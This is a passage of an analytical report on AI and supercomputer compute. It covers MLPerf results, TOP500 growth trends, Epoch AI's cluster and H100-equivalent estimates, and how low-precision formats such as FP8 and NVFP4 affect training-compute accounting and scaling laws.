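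These times are short because the runs stop at a target far short of a finished model. At about 6,300 tokens a second per chip, the GB300s would have processed some 3 billion tokens in eight minutes. In its FP8 experiment, Nvidia trained a much smaller model on 15 trillion tokens. A run of a few minutes also seldom has to recover from a failure, so MLPerf doesn't capture the time lost to failures, one of the main losses in real training.

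### What lower precision adds

*Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) describes the move from FP8 to MXFP4 in AMD's June entries. MXFP4 is a shorter format with twice the peak speed on the MI355X. Compared with AMD's entries seven months earlier, performance improved by 13 percent in training Llama 3.1 8B and by 19 percent in fine-tuning Llama 2 70B (adapting an already trained model). Other software improvements account for part of both gains, so the change of format contributed less than these percentages.

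In the Llama 2 task, MXFP4 alone never reached the quality target. AMD did most of the training in MXFP4, then switched to FP8 to recover the lost accuracy. Nvidia's November 2025 entries, the first in MLPerf to use FP4, also used FP8 for the last few training steps. Nvidia reported 42 percent more performance per chip on Llama 3.1 405B than in the previous round, from FP4 and better software combined. Using FP8 inputs to the attention calculation sped up training of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 5 percent.

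AMD's switch to FP8 shows how a quality target accounts for the effect of precision on training. An entrant can use any format, but if rounding errors slow down the learning, the extra training steps count against the result. If they prevent the model from reaching the target, there is no result. A FLOPS figure measures only the speed of the arithmetic, so a chip can reach its full FP4 rate even if the model being trained learns nothing.

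### Why the times do not convert to FLOPS

An MLPerf result is a training time in minutes, and the amount of arithmetic done in that time varies between entries. Two systems can reach the same target after different numbers of tokens, in different number formats and with different amounts of recomputation. Dividing a standard operation count by the time would hide these differences.

Training settings can affect training time more than hardware does. In MLPerf's open division, which gives entrants more freedom, the server maker HPE trained Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack of GB300s in 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up, the early phase in which the program gradually increases the size of its adjustments, cut the time to 158 minutes. Using fewer tokens per step as well cut it to 50 minutes, according to MLCommons' collection of entrants' statements. The rack's peak speed was the same throughout,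 so the almost tenfold drop in training time did not reflect faster hardware. The closed division, where the headline comparisons take place, restricts such changes.

Run times also vary by chance. Oracle (2026) ran the same image-model task ten times on 512 AMD chips, and the times ranged from 70.77 to 76.30 minutes. The official result, 74.441 minutes, is steadier than a single run, but a lead of a percent or two in MLPerf is still little evidence that one system is faster than another.

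### Why there is no long record

MLCommons regularly replaces old tasks to keep up with AI development. Only three of the seven tasks in the November 2025 round remained a year later: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 70B fine-tuning and the image generator FLUX.1. MLCommons had dropped Llama 3.1 405B, the largest task in 2025, and added DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.1 8B had only recently replaced BERT, an older and much smaller language model.

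One could try to link the rounds by multiplying the gains on overlapping tasks, but the result would depend heavily on which tasks were chosen. Four successive gains of 1.4 times, Rubin's smallest lead in November, multiply to about 4, while four gains of 2 times multiply to 16. MLPerf's tasks change to resemble current work, so it can't provide a continuous record of growth like HPL's, which goes back to 1993 because its task has stayed the same.

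### Who does not take part

Many of the companies with the largest AI clusters do not submit results to MLPerf Training. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) lists the organisations that submitted results on Nvidia hardware in November. They are mostly server makers and cloud companies, and do not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Microsoft's cloud division submitted a result using 10,240 chips, which matched the largest entry of the round but is about a tenth of the number in xAI's original Colossus cluster.

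Chip makers also choose which tasks to submit results for. Nvidia's chips were the only ones with results on every task in both 2026 rounds. AMD submitted results for three of the seven tasks in June, leaving out the largest language models. Google (2026) published ten results in November, some on its own Ironwood chips and others on Nvidia's. A company can skip tasks on which its chip would do badly, so Nvidia's wins on every task partly reflect a lack of competing results.

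### Three applications on Aurora

Scientific users of the same machine can also report very different speeds. *Precision vs. Flop/s Performance* compares three programs that ran on Aurora and were finalists for the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, an award for achievements in supercomputing. One uses a method called GW to calculate how electrons in a material interact, another simulates the effect of light on quantum materials, and the third trains AERIS, an AI weather model. The table also includes Aurora's two benchmark runs.

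| Program | Formats | Nodes | Speed (exaflops) | Teraflops per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GW | FP64 | 9,600 | 0.71 | 74 |
| Light and matter | FP64, FP32, BF16 | 10,000 | 1.87 | 187 |
| AERIS | FP32, BF16 | 10,080 | 10.2 | 1,012 |
| HPL | FP64 | 9,234 | 1.012 | 110 |
| HPL-MxP | BF16, FP32, FP64 | 9,500 | 11.64 | 1,225 |

AERIS ran at 14 times the speed of the GW program. Most of that gap comes from the number formats, since HPL-MxP ran 11 times as fast as HPL per node on the same hardware. The GW program used the hardware efficiently, reaching two-thirds of HPL's speed per node. That is exceptionally high for a scientific application and far above the roughly 1 percent of peak that memory-limited programs reach.

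AERIS reached 83 percent of HPL-MxP's speed per node. Although HPL-MxP leaves out much of what AI training involves, it was a reasonable guide to training speed here, probably because both programs spend much of their time multiplying BF16 matrices. *AERIS* (2025) gives a BF16 peak of 458 teraflops for each of the six GPUs in a node. On 10,080 nodes that comes to 27.7 exaflops, so AERIS ran at 37 percent of that peak, close to the MFU of Llama 3.1 on H100s.

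The light-and-matter program also used BF16, but its speed per node was less than a fifth of AERIS's. As with emulation, a fast format speeds up only the parts of a program that can use it.

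## Growth rates of listed supercomputers and AI clusters

The combined measured FP64 speed of the machines on the TOP500 list has doubled about every 25 months since 2013. The calculated 16-bit peak speed of the leading AI clusters doubled about every nine months between 2019 and early 2025. The difference between these two measures hardly affected the comparison up to early 2025, but it matters a great deal for the chips that companies have installed since.

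### The date of the first exaflop

| Year | Machine | Measure | Speed (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Summit (US) | A genetics program, mostly in 16-bit arithmetic | 1.88 |
| 2020 | Fugaku | HPL-AI, now called HPL-MxP | 1.42 |
| 2022 | Frontier | HPL | 1.10 |
| not yet | LineShine holds the record | HPCG | 0.022 |

Summit scored 0.122 exaflops on HPL when it took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2018. That same month, Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced the genetics result, which it reported in "exaops". The genetics program got its speed from the 16-bit matrix units in Summit's Nvidia V100 chips. Summit has 27,648 of these chips, with a combined 16-bit peak of about 3.5 exaflops.

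The Next Platform's headline on Frontier's HPL run in May 2022 declared that supercomputing had "officially" broken the exascale barrier. A Chinese machine, Sunway OceanLight, may have done so first. Press reports in 2021 credited it with about 1.05 exaflops on HPL that March, but its owner never submitted the run to TOP500.

The HPCG record has risen only from Fugaku's 16 petaflops in late 2020 to LineShine's 22 in 2026. At that pace, it would take nearly 70 more years to reach an exaflop. At the average pace since 2018, when Summit held the record with 2.9 petaflops, it would get there in about 2040. Both forecasts are unreliable because they are based on so few record holders.

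### TOP500 performance since 1993

| List | Total HPL performance (petaflops) | Doubling time since the previous row (months) |
|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 0.0011 | – |
| June 2003 | 0.375 | 14 |
| June 2008 | 11.7 | 12 |
| June 2013 | 223 | 14 |
| June 2018 | 1,220 | 24 |
| June 2023 | 5,240 | 29 |
| November 2026 | 19,570 | 22 |

The combined performance of the 500 listed supercomputers grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year from 1993 to 2013, and has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since then. If the earlier pace had continued, the total would now be about 800 exaflops instead of 19.57.

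ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports that the total for the November 2026 list rose by only 4.4 percent in six months. At that rate, it would take eight years to double. The list had 27 new systems, which TOP500 called a record low "by a wide margin", and replacing the whole list at that pace would take more than nine years. The score needed for a place in the top 50 rose faster, by 12 percent.

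One list with little growth is weak evidence of a new slowdown, though. In the six months before June 2026, the total rose by 25 percent, from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflops according to TOP500, and LineShine and HPC7 account for about three-quarters of the increase. The ten fastest machines have half of the list's total performance, so growth from one list to the next depends mostly on whether a very large machine has just been added. But there were other signs of weakness before 2026. The Next Platform (2025) counted 45 new machines in November 2025, with a combined peak of 1.48 exaflops, about half the capacity added in June 2025 and a third of that added in November 2024.

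### Why the list slowed down

Slower chip progress is probably the main reason. The largest supercomputers already draw tens of megawatts, so the speed of the next one depends heavily on how much arithmetic it can do per watt. In 2007 the most efficient listed machine did about 0.36 gigaflops per watt on HPL. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites 4.5 for 2013 and 65 for 2023. Efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year from 2007 to 2013, but only 1.31 a year from 2013 to 2023. At constant power, a yearly factor of 1.31 doubles a machine's speed every 31 months.

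Efficiency has improved even more slowly since then. KAIROS, a French machine that led the efficiency ranking in June 2026, reached 73.3 gigaflops per watt, a gain of only about 5 percent a year over the 2023 figure. Nvidia's newest chips have replaced FP64 circuitry with circuitry for shorter formats, so their FP64 peaks suggest little chance of a return to the old pace.

Budgets have grown too slowly to make up for this. Pilz and colleagues put Summit's cost at about $200 million in 2025 dollars, and El Capitan cost $600 million. El Capitan therefore cost about three times as much as Summit, and its first HPL score was 12 times Summit's score from six years earlier. Over roughly the same period, the hardware cost of the leading AI cluster rose to an estimated $7 billion, for xAI's Colossus. Governments pay for most of the largest machines on the TOP500 list, and no government has matched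 that increase.

Many AI clusters are missing from the TOP500 list because their owners have little reason to run HPL. The benchmark takes up machine time that could be used to train a model, and competitors can learn how large the machine is from a published score. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes running HPL as a distraction for the owners of private clusters. 翁 quotes the list's organisers as saying that growth has moved to "AI factories".

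Leaving out a single cluster can substantially lower the list's total. Colossus, which is not listed, has 200,000 chips. If each matched the 42.5 teraflops that JUPITER Booster averaged per chip on HPL, Colossus would score 8.5 exaflops. That is almost four times LineShine's score and would increase the list's total by 43 percent. The estimate is optimistic because larger machines usually lose more time to communication.

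But the slowdown began around 2013, and Pilz and colleagues found that AI systems with more than 10,000 chips were still rare in 2019. AI clusters missing from the list therefore cannot explain the first years of slower growth. They could explain why the list's growth has not recovered during the recent boom in spending on chips. Shilov (2026) also favours this explanation in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*.

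Unlisted Chinese machines probably have a smaller effect. CDRinfo reported that China had 227 systems and 31.9 percent of the total performance on the November 2019 list. Xinhua counted 18 in November 2026. Pilz and colleagues date the end of Chinese submissions to 2022 and suggest that owners wanted to avoid American scrutiny and sanctions. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) stated that China was known to have several exascale-class machines outside the list. LineShine has since joined the list, but TOP500 noted in November that no other big Chinese system had followed it.

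Adding 6 exaflops for the unlisted Chinese machines, a generous estimate for three or four of them, would shorten the list's doubling time since 2013 only from 24.9 months to 23.5. Their omission affects national rankings much more than the growth rate.

### How Pilz and colleagues measured AI clusters

Pilz and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation Epoch AI, built a dataset of what they call AI supercomputers. They included a system if it had AI chips on a single campus and at least 1 percent of the speed of the leading system at the time. The definition covers scientific machines such as Summit as well as company clusters.

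1. *Search.* The researchers ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", one 12-day window at a time, from 2019 to early 2025. The searches found more than 20,000 web pages.
2. *Extract.* A language model picked out the names and chip counts of possible machines. Removing duplicates left about 2,500 mentions.
3. *Check.* The researchers verified the candidates by hand and added machines from other sources, including the TOP500 list and MLPerf results. They ended up with 825 entries, of which 470 passed their filters. The filters removed planned machines, likely duplicates and doubtful reports.
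4. *Calculate.* They multiplied each machine's chip count by the chip's advertised peak without sparsity.
5. *Fit.* They fitted a trend to the 57 machines that had ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7. That interval corresponds to a doubling time of 8.4 to 9.5 months. The performance of company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and that of public machines by a factor of 1.9.

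The main figures use 16-bit peaks, which were available for 92 percent of the systems. Using each chip's fastest format would have made some early machines look too powerful, because their chips supported 8-bit arithmetic before developers commonly trained models with it. However, the paper acknowledges that 16-bit peaks don't reflect the speed companies gained by moving to 8 bits.

The narrow confidence interval accounts for the scatter of known machines around the trend, but not for the effect of machines missing from the dataset. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset captures only 10 to 20 percent of global capacity. Coverage also varies widely by company. They found about 43 percent of Meta's reported chips, less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's chips.

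Low coverage affects an estimate of total capacity much more than it affects a growth rate. If the researchers missed the same share of leading machines every year, their growth rate would be roughly right. If companies became more willing to announce large clusters as AI became fashionable, the true rate would be lower than the estimate, and if they became more secretive, it would be higher. Very large sites are hard to hide, so there is some reason to trust the trend among the largest machines.

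The measured growth rate also depends on the starting point. Several machines from 2017 and 2018 were well above the later trend, and Summit was one of the largest. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had a 16-bit peak of about 198 exaflops, 57 times Summit's. (A footnote in the paper gives a speed for Summit that is ten times too high, but the main text correctly gives the ratio as "over 50 times".) Growth of 57 times in a little over six years is a doubling about every 13 months. The record therefore grew more slowly than the performance of typical top-ten newcomers, which doubled every nine months.

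The paper also understates the growth of traditional supercomputers. It cites a rate of 1.45 times a year for the top TOP500 machine from 1994 to 2023, but the record rose from 170 gigaflops on the November 1994 list to 1.194 exaflops on the November 2023 list, or about 1.7 times a year. More recently, from Summit to El Capitan, the rate was about 1.5 times a year, a doubling every 20 months. The conclusion that AI clusters grew faster still holds, since Colossus was 57 times as fast as Summit, while El Capitan was only 12 times as fast.

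### More chips, faster chips and shorter numbers

Pilz and colleagues attribute the 2.5-fold annual growth about equally to the number of chips and the performance per chip, which each grew 1.6-fold a year. The split is similar between Summit and Colossus. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips, and each chip had 7.9 times the 16-bit peak performance.

Lower precision accounts for none of the 7.9, because both peaks are for 16-bit formats. Its overall contribution depends on which formats the two machines would have used.

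| Format on Summit's V100 | Format on Colossus's H100 | Speedup per chip | Part due to shorter numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 7.9 times | none |
| 16-bit | FP8 | 16 times | 2 times |
| FP32 | FP8 | 126 times | 16 times |

In the last row, moving from FP32 to 16-bit on the V100 would have made the arithmetic eight times as fast, since the chip's FP32 peak is 15.7 teraflops. FP8 on the H100 doubles the speed again. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, shorter number formats account for 57 percent of the 126-fold speedup. This row applies only to developers who had not yet moved to 16-bit training in 2019, and many had.

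The trends for company machines support the middle row. Their performance grew by a factor of 2.7 a year at 16-bit and 3.0 a year with each machine's fastest format. The difference is about 11 percent a year, which compounds to a factor of 1.9 over the period, close to the doubling from 16-bit to 8-bit peaks. If this extra growth also applied to the half of the general trend that comes from faster chips, lower precision would account for a little under a fifth of that half.

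AI clusters pulled ahead of the TOP500 list until early 2025 mainly because companies bought far more chips, not because the clusters' speeds were quoted for lower-precision numbers. In FP64, Colossus would have about 62 times Summit's peak, slightly more than the 57 times in 16-bit, because the H100 has FP64 matrix units and the V100 does not. The two formats would no longer give similar ratios for a cluster of B300s, which have very little FP64 speed.

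### H100-equivalents

Analysts often express a stock of different chips as H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. The precision must be stated because the count depends on it. LineShine's peak equals that of about 41,000 H100s in FP64 but only 11,000 in 16-bit formats.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes Epoch AI's method as dividing a chip's FP8 or INT8 peak by the H100's. *Huawei Horinger*, a site page from Epoch AI's data centre project, follows this rule. It equates 81,000 H100-equivalents with 1.60 × 10^20 8-bit operations a second. That is 1,975 trillion per H100-equivalent, which matches the H100's FP8 peak after rounding.

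The table converts a stock of 400,000 chips, 100,000 of each type, at two precisions. The MI250X, the chip in Frontier, has the same peak in INT8 as in FP16.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (teraflops) | 8-bit peak (trillion operations a second) | H100-equivalents at 16-bit | H100-equivalents at 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X | 383 | 383 | 39,000 | 19,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
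| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 227,000 | 227,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 404,000 | 884,000 |
| Total | | | 770,000 | 1,230,000 |

The 8-bit total is 60 percent higher, almost entirely because of Rubin. The H100 and B300 count the same either way, but Rubin's share of the stock rises from 52 to 72 percent.

As companies install Rubin chips, capacity counted in 8-bit H100-equivalents will grow faster than capacity counted at 16-bit. The 8-bit count may also overstate the gain in useful speed. In the November MLPerf round, Rubin's speedup over the GB300 in training DeepSeek-V3 was much closer to the ratio of their 16-bit peaks than to the ratio of their FP8 peaks.

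The choice of precision may affect comparisons between countries. For March 2025, Pilz and colleagues give American machines in their dataset 9.1 × 10^20 FLOPS and Chinese ones 1.9 × 10^20, a ratio of 4.8, which is consistent with their 16-bit shares of about 75 and 15 percent. In H100-equivalents, the totals are 850,000 and 110,000, a ratio of 7.7.

Missing data may be one reason. The researchers often knew a Chinese system's reported speed but not its chip type, and may have had only a 16-bit figure for such a system. Dividing a 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit peak halves the result. One of the totals could also be wrong, since the paper's text gives the American lead as "almost 9 times", which matches neither ratio.

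### Epoch AI's later data

Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the largest single AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the largest was a Google site at 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus reached 100,000 the following month and 200,000 in February 2025, and an Amazon site used by Anthropic reached 300,000 in June 2025.

This may not mean that growth has accelerated from the nine-month doubling time. The new series covers less than two years and follows only the record holder, while the old one covered six years and followed systems that entered the top ten. The change from 16-bit to 8-bit peaks makes little difference so far, at least for sites built with H100s and Blackwell chips.

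翁 cites an Epoch AI estimate that world AI computing capacity exceeds 15 million H100-equivalents and that the amount added each quarter is growing by 2.5 times a year. According to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), five American cloud companies held 71 percent of that capacity at the end of 2025.

If all 15 million H100-equivalents were actual H100s and matched JUPITER Booster's average HPL performance per GPU, they would reach about 640 exaflops on HPL, not far below the 800 exaflops the TOP500 list would have reached at its old pace. That figure is an upper limit for this stock, and the true total is probably much lower, because a B300 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents but has less than a fiftieth of an H100's FP64 peak.

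### Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2

Epoch AI's November 2026 article *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* put Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2, the successor to xAI's first Colossus, is the world's largest site. Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies about 1.16 million at Colossus 2.

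Epoch AI estimated the site's computing power indirectly. It judged when each building began operating from satellite images, looking for signs such as moving fans on the cooling towers and cars parked outside. It also used company disclosures, a model of the cooling equipment, and assumptions about which Ascend chips Huawei had installed. The estimate assumes that about 76 percent of the rack space was occupied. Full racks would raise the total to about 107,000 H100-equivalents, or 9 percent of Colossus 2.

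Using a different number format can change the ratio much more. The next table assumes that Colossus 2 uses Blackwell chips, as xAI announced, and that Huawei's chips run INT8 at twice their 16-bit rate. Speeds are in 10^21 operations per second.

| Basis | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit for both, as Epoch AI counts | 0.16 | 2.3 | 7% |
| 16-bit for both | 0.08 | 1.1 | 7% |
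| 16-bit for Horinger, FP8 for Colossus 2 | 0.08 | 2.3 | 3.5% |
| INT8 for Horinger, FP4 for Colossus 2 | 0.16 | 4.6 to 6.9 | 2.3 to 3.5% |
| INT8 for both, if Colossus 2 had only B300s | 0.16 | 0.08 | about 210% |

The 7 percent figure is the same at 16 bits and 8 bits, so it is a reasonable summary of raw capacity. For training, the third row may be more realistic, because the Ascend 910B and 910C, which Epoch AI believes Huawei uses at the site, have INT8 circuits but no FP8, and INT8 is harder to train with. The last row is not a sensible way to compare the two sites, because Nvidia removed most of the B300's INT8 circuitry.

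Horinger also needs more power for the same peak speed. Its 170 megawatts work out to 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while a real H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including the allowance Pilz and colleagues use for other server equipment. Huawei's site is therefore about a third less efficient, at least by peak 8-bit speed, than one built from H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

Horinger's growth rate, like the TOP500's, depends on the dates chosen. Its capacity rose from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, doubling about every seven months, which is about the same rate as the world record. Epoch AI projects 141,000 for early 2028, which would slow the doubling time to nearly two years from August 2026. Capacity jumps when a new building opens, so a rate calculated from two dates can mostly reflect how many buildings opened between them.

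## Counting the compute of a training run across precisions

Precision affects an estimate of training compute, the total FLOP spent on training one model, only when an analyst works it out from the hardware. Nvidia's 8-bit training experiment took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP in both its BF16 and its MXFP8 versions, counted from the model itself. A hardware-based estimate can double or halve if the analyst assumes the wrong number format.

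### Two ways to estimate training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes both methods. Counting operations uses the same rule of thumb as model FLOPs utilization (MFU):

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For Nvidia's experiment, this gives 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23. The formula does not include the number of bits. If the developer trains on the data twice, every token counts twice.

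The rule is approximate. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer for the original 2017 Transformer model and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Multiplying six by the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens gives 9.6 × 10^18, over a third more. Most of the difference comes from the tables that turn words into numbers, which contain many parameters but require almost no arithmetic. These tables hold a much smaller share of a large model's parameters.

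The hardware method needs no information about the model:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 30 days and discloses nothing else. An analyst assumes 40 percent utilization and then has to choose a peak FLOPS figure.

| Assumed format | Peak per chip (teraflops) | Assumed utilization | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
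| BF16 | 989 | 40% | 1.03 × 10^25 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 40% | 2.05 × 10^25 |
| FP8, with a lower utilization | 1,979 | 28% | 1.44 × 10^25 |

The first two estimates differ by a factor of two because the analyst changed the peak but kept the same utilization. But programs rarely run twice as fast in FP8. In Nvidia's test on a B300, 8-bit matrix multiplications ran about 1.4 times as fast as BF16 ones. With that speedup, a program that reached 40 percent of the BF16 peak would reach only 28 percent of the FP8 peak, as in the last row. If the run used FP8, the BF16 estimate would then be 29 percent too low, and the FP8 estimate with unadjusted utilization would be 43 percent too high.

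The error can be larger with FP4. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a report on a small language model, gives a speed-up of only about 20 percent for NVFP4 training over BF16. The B300's FP4 peak is six times its BF16 peak. If switching to FP4 gave the same speed-up on that chip, a program that reached 40 percent of the BF16 peak would reach only 8 percent of the FP4 peak. An analyst who assumed 40 percent of the FP4 peak would overstate the compute fivefold.

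### Epoch AI's rules for unknown formats

*Estimation*, the guide to Epoch AI's database of AI models, favours counting operations because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilization, which is typically 30 to 50 percent for large runs. When a developer does not disclose the model's size or data, Epoch AI uses the hardware method and sometimes has to infer the number format from the date and the developer.

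Models from before 2019 typically used FP32. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, Epoch AI assumed FP16 because a major company had trained it. The developers had reported about 2,500 days of computing on one V100 chip. At the chip's FP16 peak of 125 teraflops and 30 percent utilization, the estimate is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Using the FP32 peak of 15.7 teraflops instead would have reduced the estimate to about an eighth of this figure.

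Epoch AI applies no multiplier for precision, so an FP8 operation counts the same as an FP32 one. It also records integer operations in the same column for some older models.

Developers often don't report the number format used in training. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) used a language model to search technical reports and code, and identified the format for 272 of 837 notable models. A manual check of 194 cases found eight errors. The larger problem is that developers of many recent high-profile models have published too little for anyone to determine the format.

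Epoch AI labels each estimate with a 90 percent confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" a factor of 10 and "Speculative" a factor of 31. A twofold error from confusing BF16 with FP8 therefore fits within even the narrowest interval. Greater uncertainty can lower an estimate's confidence level. Epoch AI gives MedBERT, a medical language model, as an example of a "Likely" estimate. Its developers trained it on one V100 for a week but reported neither the precision nor whether they used the chip's matrix units, which could change the result by a factor of four.

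The number format is seldom the main source of uncertainty for a single model, but it can matter more for a trend. Errors in guessed utilization partly cancel across many models, but if developers move to FP8 while analysts keep assuming BF16, most of the resulting errors are in the same direction.

### Chip time in BF16 and MXFP8

The same 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP can take different amounts of chip time depending on the precision used. On B300s running at 40 percent of their BF16 peak, training Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model would take about 9,300 chip-days. It would take about 6,600 if MXFP8 were 1.4 times as fast, and about 4,600 if MXFP8 were twice as fast, which is the ratio of the two peak speeds.

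The experiment itself did not achieve these savings. Mishra and colleagues only simulated MXFP8, so their 3,072 chips, of the H100's generation, still multiplied BF16 numbers. An analyst who saw "MXFP8" in the paper's title and applied the FP8 peak would get double the right answer. The hardware method requires the peak for the format in which the chips multiply, which may not be the low-precision format that a paper studies.

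The MXFP8 and BF16 versions were almost equally accurate, so on this evidence 8-bit operations are worth about as much as 16-bit ones.

### Results in 4-bit formats

By coincidence, Nvidia's first long 4-bit run also comes to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares this model, which has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, with an FP8 version. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1 percent higher for most of the run and just over 1.5 percent higher near the end, as the training program made smaller adjustments to the model's weights.

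Test scores barely changed on average. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the FP8 model 62.62. The 4-bit model did better on a set of arithmetic word problems (92.3 against 89.1) and worse on programming (56.7 against 59.5). Nvidia suspects noise in the programming tests, which is plausible, but noise could also explain the gains elsewhere.

Larger and more recent runs have smaller gaps. The table uses parameters per token to calculate the FLOP.

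| Experiment | Format | Parameters per token | Tokens | FLOP | Gap at or near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | MXFP8 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | under 0.5% in perplexity, against BF16 |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | NVFP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | just over 1.5% in loss, against FP8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVFP4 | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 | under 0.4% in loss, against short BF16 runs |
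| Mosaic recipe, dense model | NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 | under 1.2% in loss, against BF16 |
| Mosaic recipe, mixture of experts | NVFP4 | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10^22 | under 0.81% in loss, against BF16 |

The perplexity figure is not directly comparable with the others, because perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. At a loss of 2, a 1.5 percent rise in loss raises perplexity by about 3 percent. The difference between the 8-bit and 4-bit results is therefore larger than it appears in the table.

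*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest 4-bit training run known to its developers at Nvidia. Because they had no complete BF16 version for comparison, they copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each copy in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens. The average gap between the BF16 copies and the 4-bit model stayed below 0.4 percent. This is a weaker test than a second full run, because each copy started from weights produced by 4-bit training. It shows how much accuracy a late switch to BF16 would recover, but a model trained in BF16 from the start might have done better.

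The BF16 copy taken at 16 trillion tokens and the 4-bit run ended only 0.03 percent apart, but that figure is misleading because training became unstable around then in both formats, and the gap shrank while both were getting worse. Switching to BF16 did not stop the instability, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not the main problem.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of rounding and scaling the numbers and combined the best into the "Mosaic" recipe. Compared with Nvidia's 2025 recipe, Mosaic cut the gap by 0.24 percentage points on the dense model and 0.36 on the mixture of experts. Weaker recipes often looked better early on, and the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments are a poor guide to 4-bit training.

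"4-bit training" also overstates how much of the arithmetic uses 4 bits. In the 12-billion-parameter model, Nvidia kept the attention calculation and 16 percent of the linear layers, which multiply data by weights, in BF16. When it put every linear layer in FP4, training failed. The 8-billion-parameter Mosaic model failed in the same way after 300 billion tokens. Dory was trained with even its first and last layers in NVFP4, but the whole model was switched to BF16 after 4.5 trillion of its 6 trillion tokens.

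### What a 4-bit FLOP is worth

Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in each of two 4-bit formats, NVFP4 and MXFP4. The final loss was 1.5 percent higher than BF16's with NVFP4 and 2.5 percent higher with MXFP4. Matching the NVFP4 loss with MXFP4 took 1.36 trillion tokens, which raised the compute from 4.8 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In this experiment, an MXFP4 operation was therefore worth about 0.74 of an NVFP4 operation.

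If closing each percentage point of the loss gap took 36 percent more tokens, closing the remaining 1.5-point gap to BF16 would take about 59 percent more. An NVFP4 operation would then be worth roughly 0.63 of a BF16 one. With a speed-up of 2, NVFP4 would still reach a given loss in less machine time than BF16, but with Dory's speed-up of 1.2 it would need more. This is a rough extrapolation from one model, and newer recipes have reduced the gap. Finishing a run in BF16 reduces it further and adds little machine time.

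### Fewer bits as fewer parameters

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. A common form is

loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to many small training runs. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, published the first such law for training at different precisions. They proposed that a model trained with fewer bits behaves like a smaller model, and replaced *N* with an effective parameter count:

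*N*eff = *N* × (1 - *e*^(-*P*/γ))^3

*P* is the number of bits and γ measures how sensitive the model is to losing them. The cube accounts for the three things that lose precision: the weights, the activations (the intermediate results that pass between layers) and the stored data that attention uses. Each has its own constants, including an offset that the short formula omits.

For the weights, γ is 2.6745 and the offset is 0.3037. At 8 bits, the exponent is 0.3037 - 8/2.6745 = -2.69, so the factor is 1 - *e*^-2.69 = 0.93. The same calculation gives the other factors.

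| | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Activations | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Attention data | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Effective share of parameters | 0.83 | 0.19 |

By this law, an 8-billion-parameter model acts like one with 6.6 billion parameters in 8-bit training and 1.5 billion in 4-bit training.

Operations on shorter numbers also take less compute, and Kumar and colleagues assumed that the compute per operation is proportional to the number of bits. The next table shows how large a model could be trained at other precisions with the same compute and number of tokens as an 8-billion-parameter model in 16 bits.

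| Bits | Parameters the budget allows (billions) | Effective parameters (billions) |
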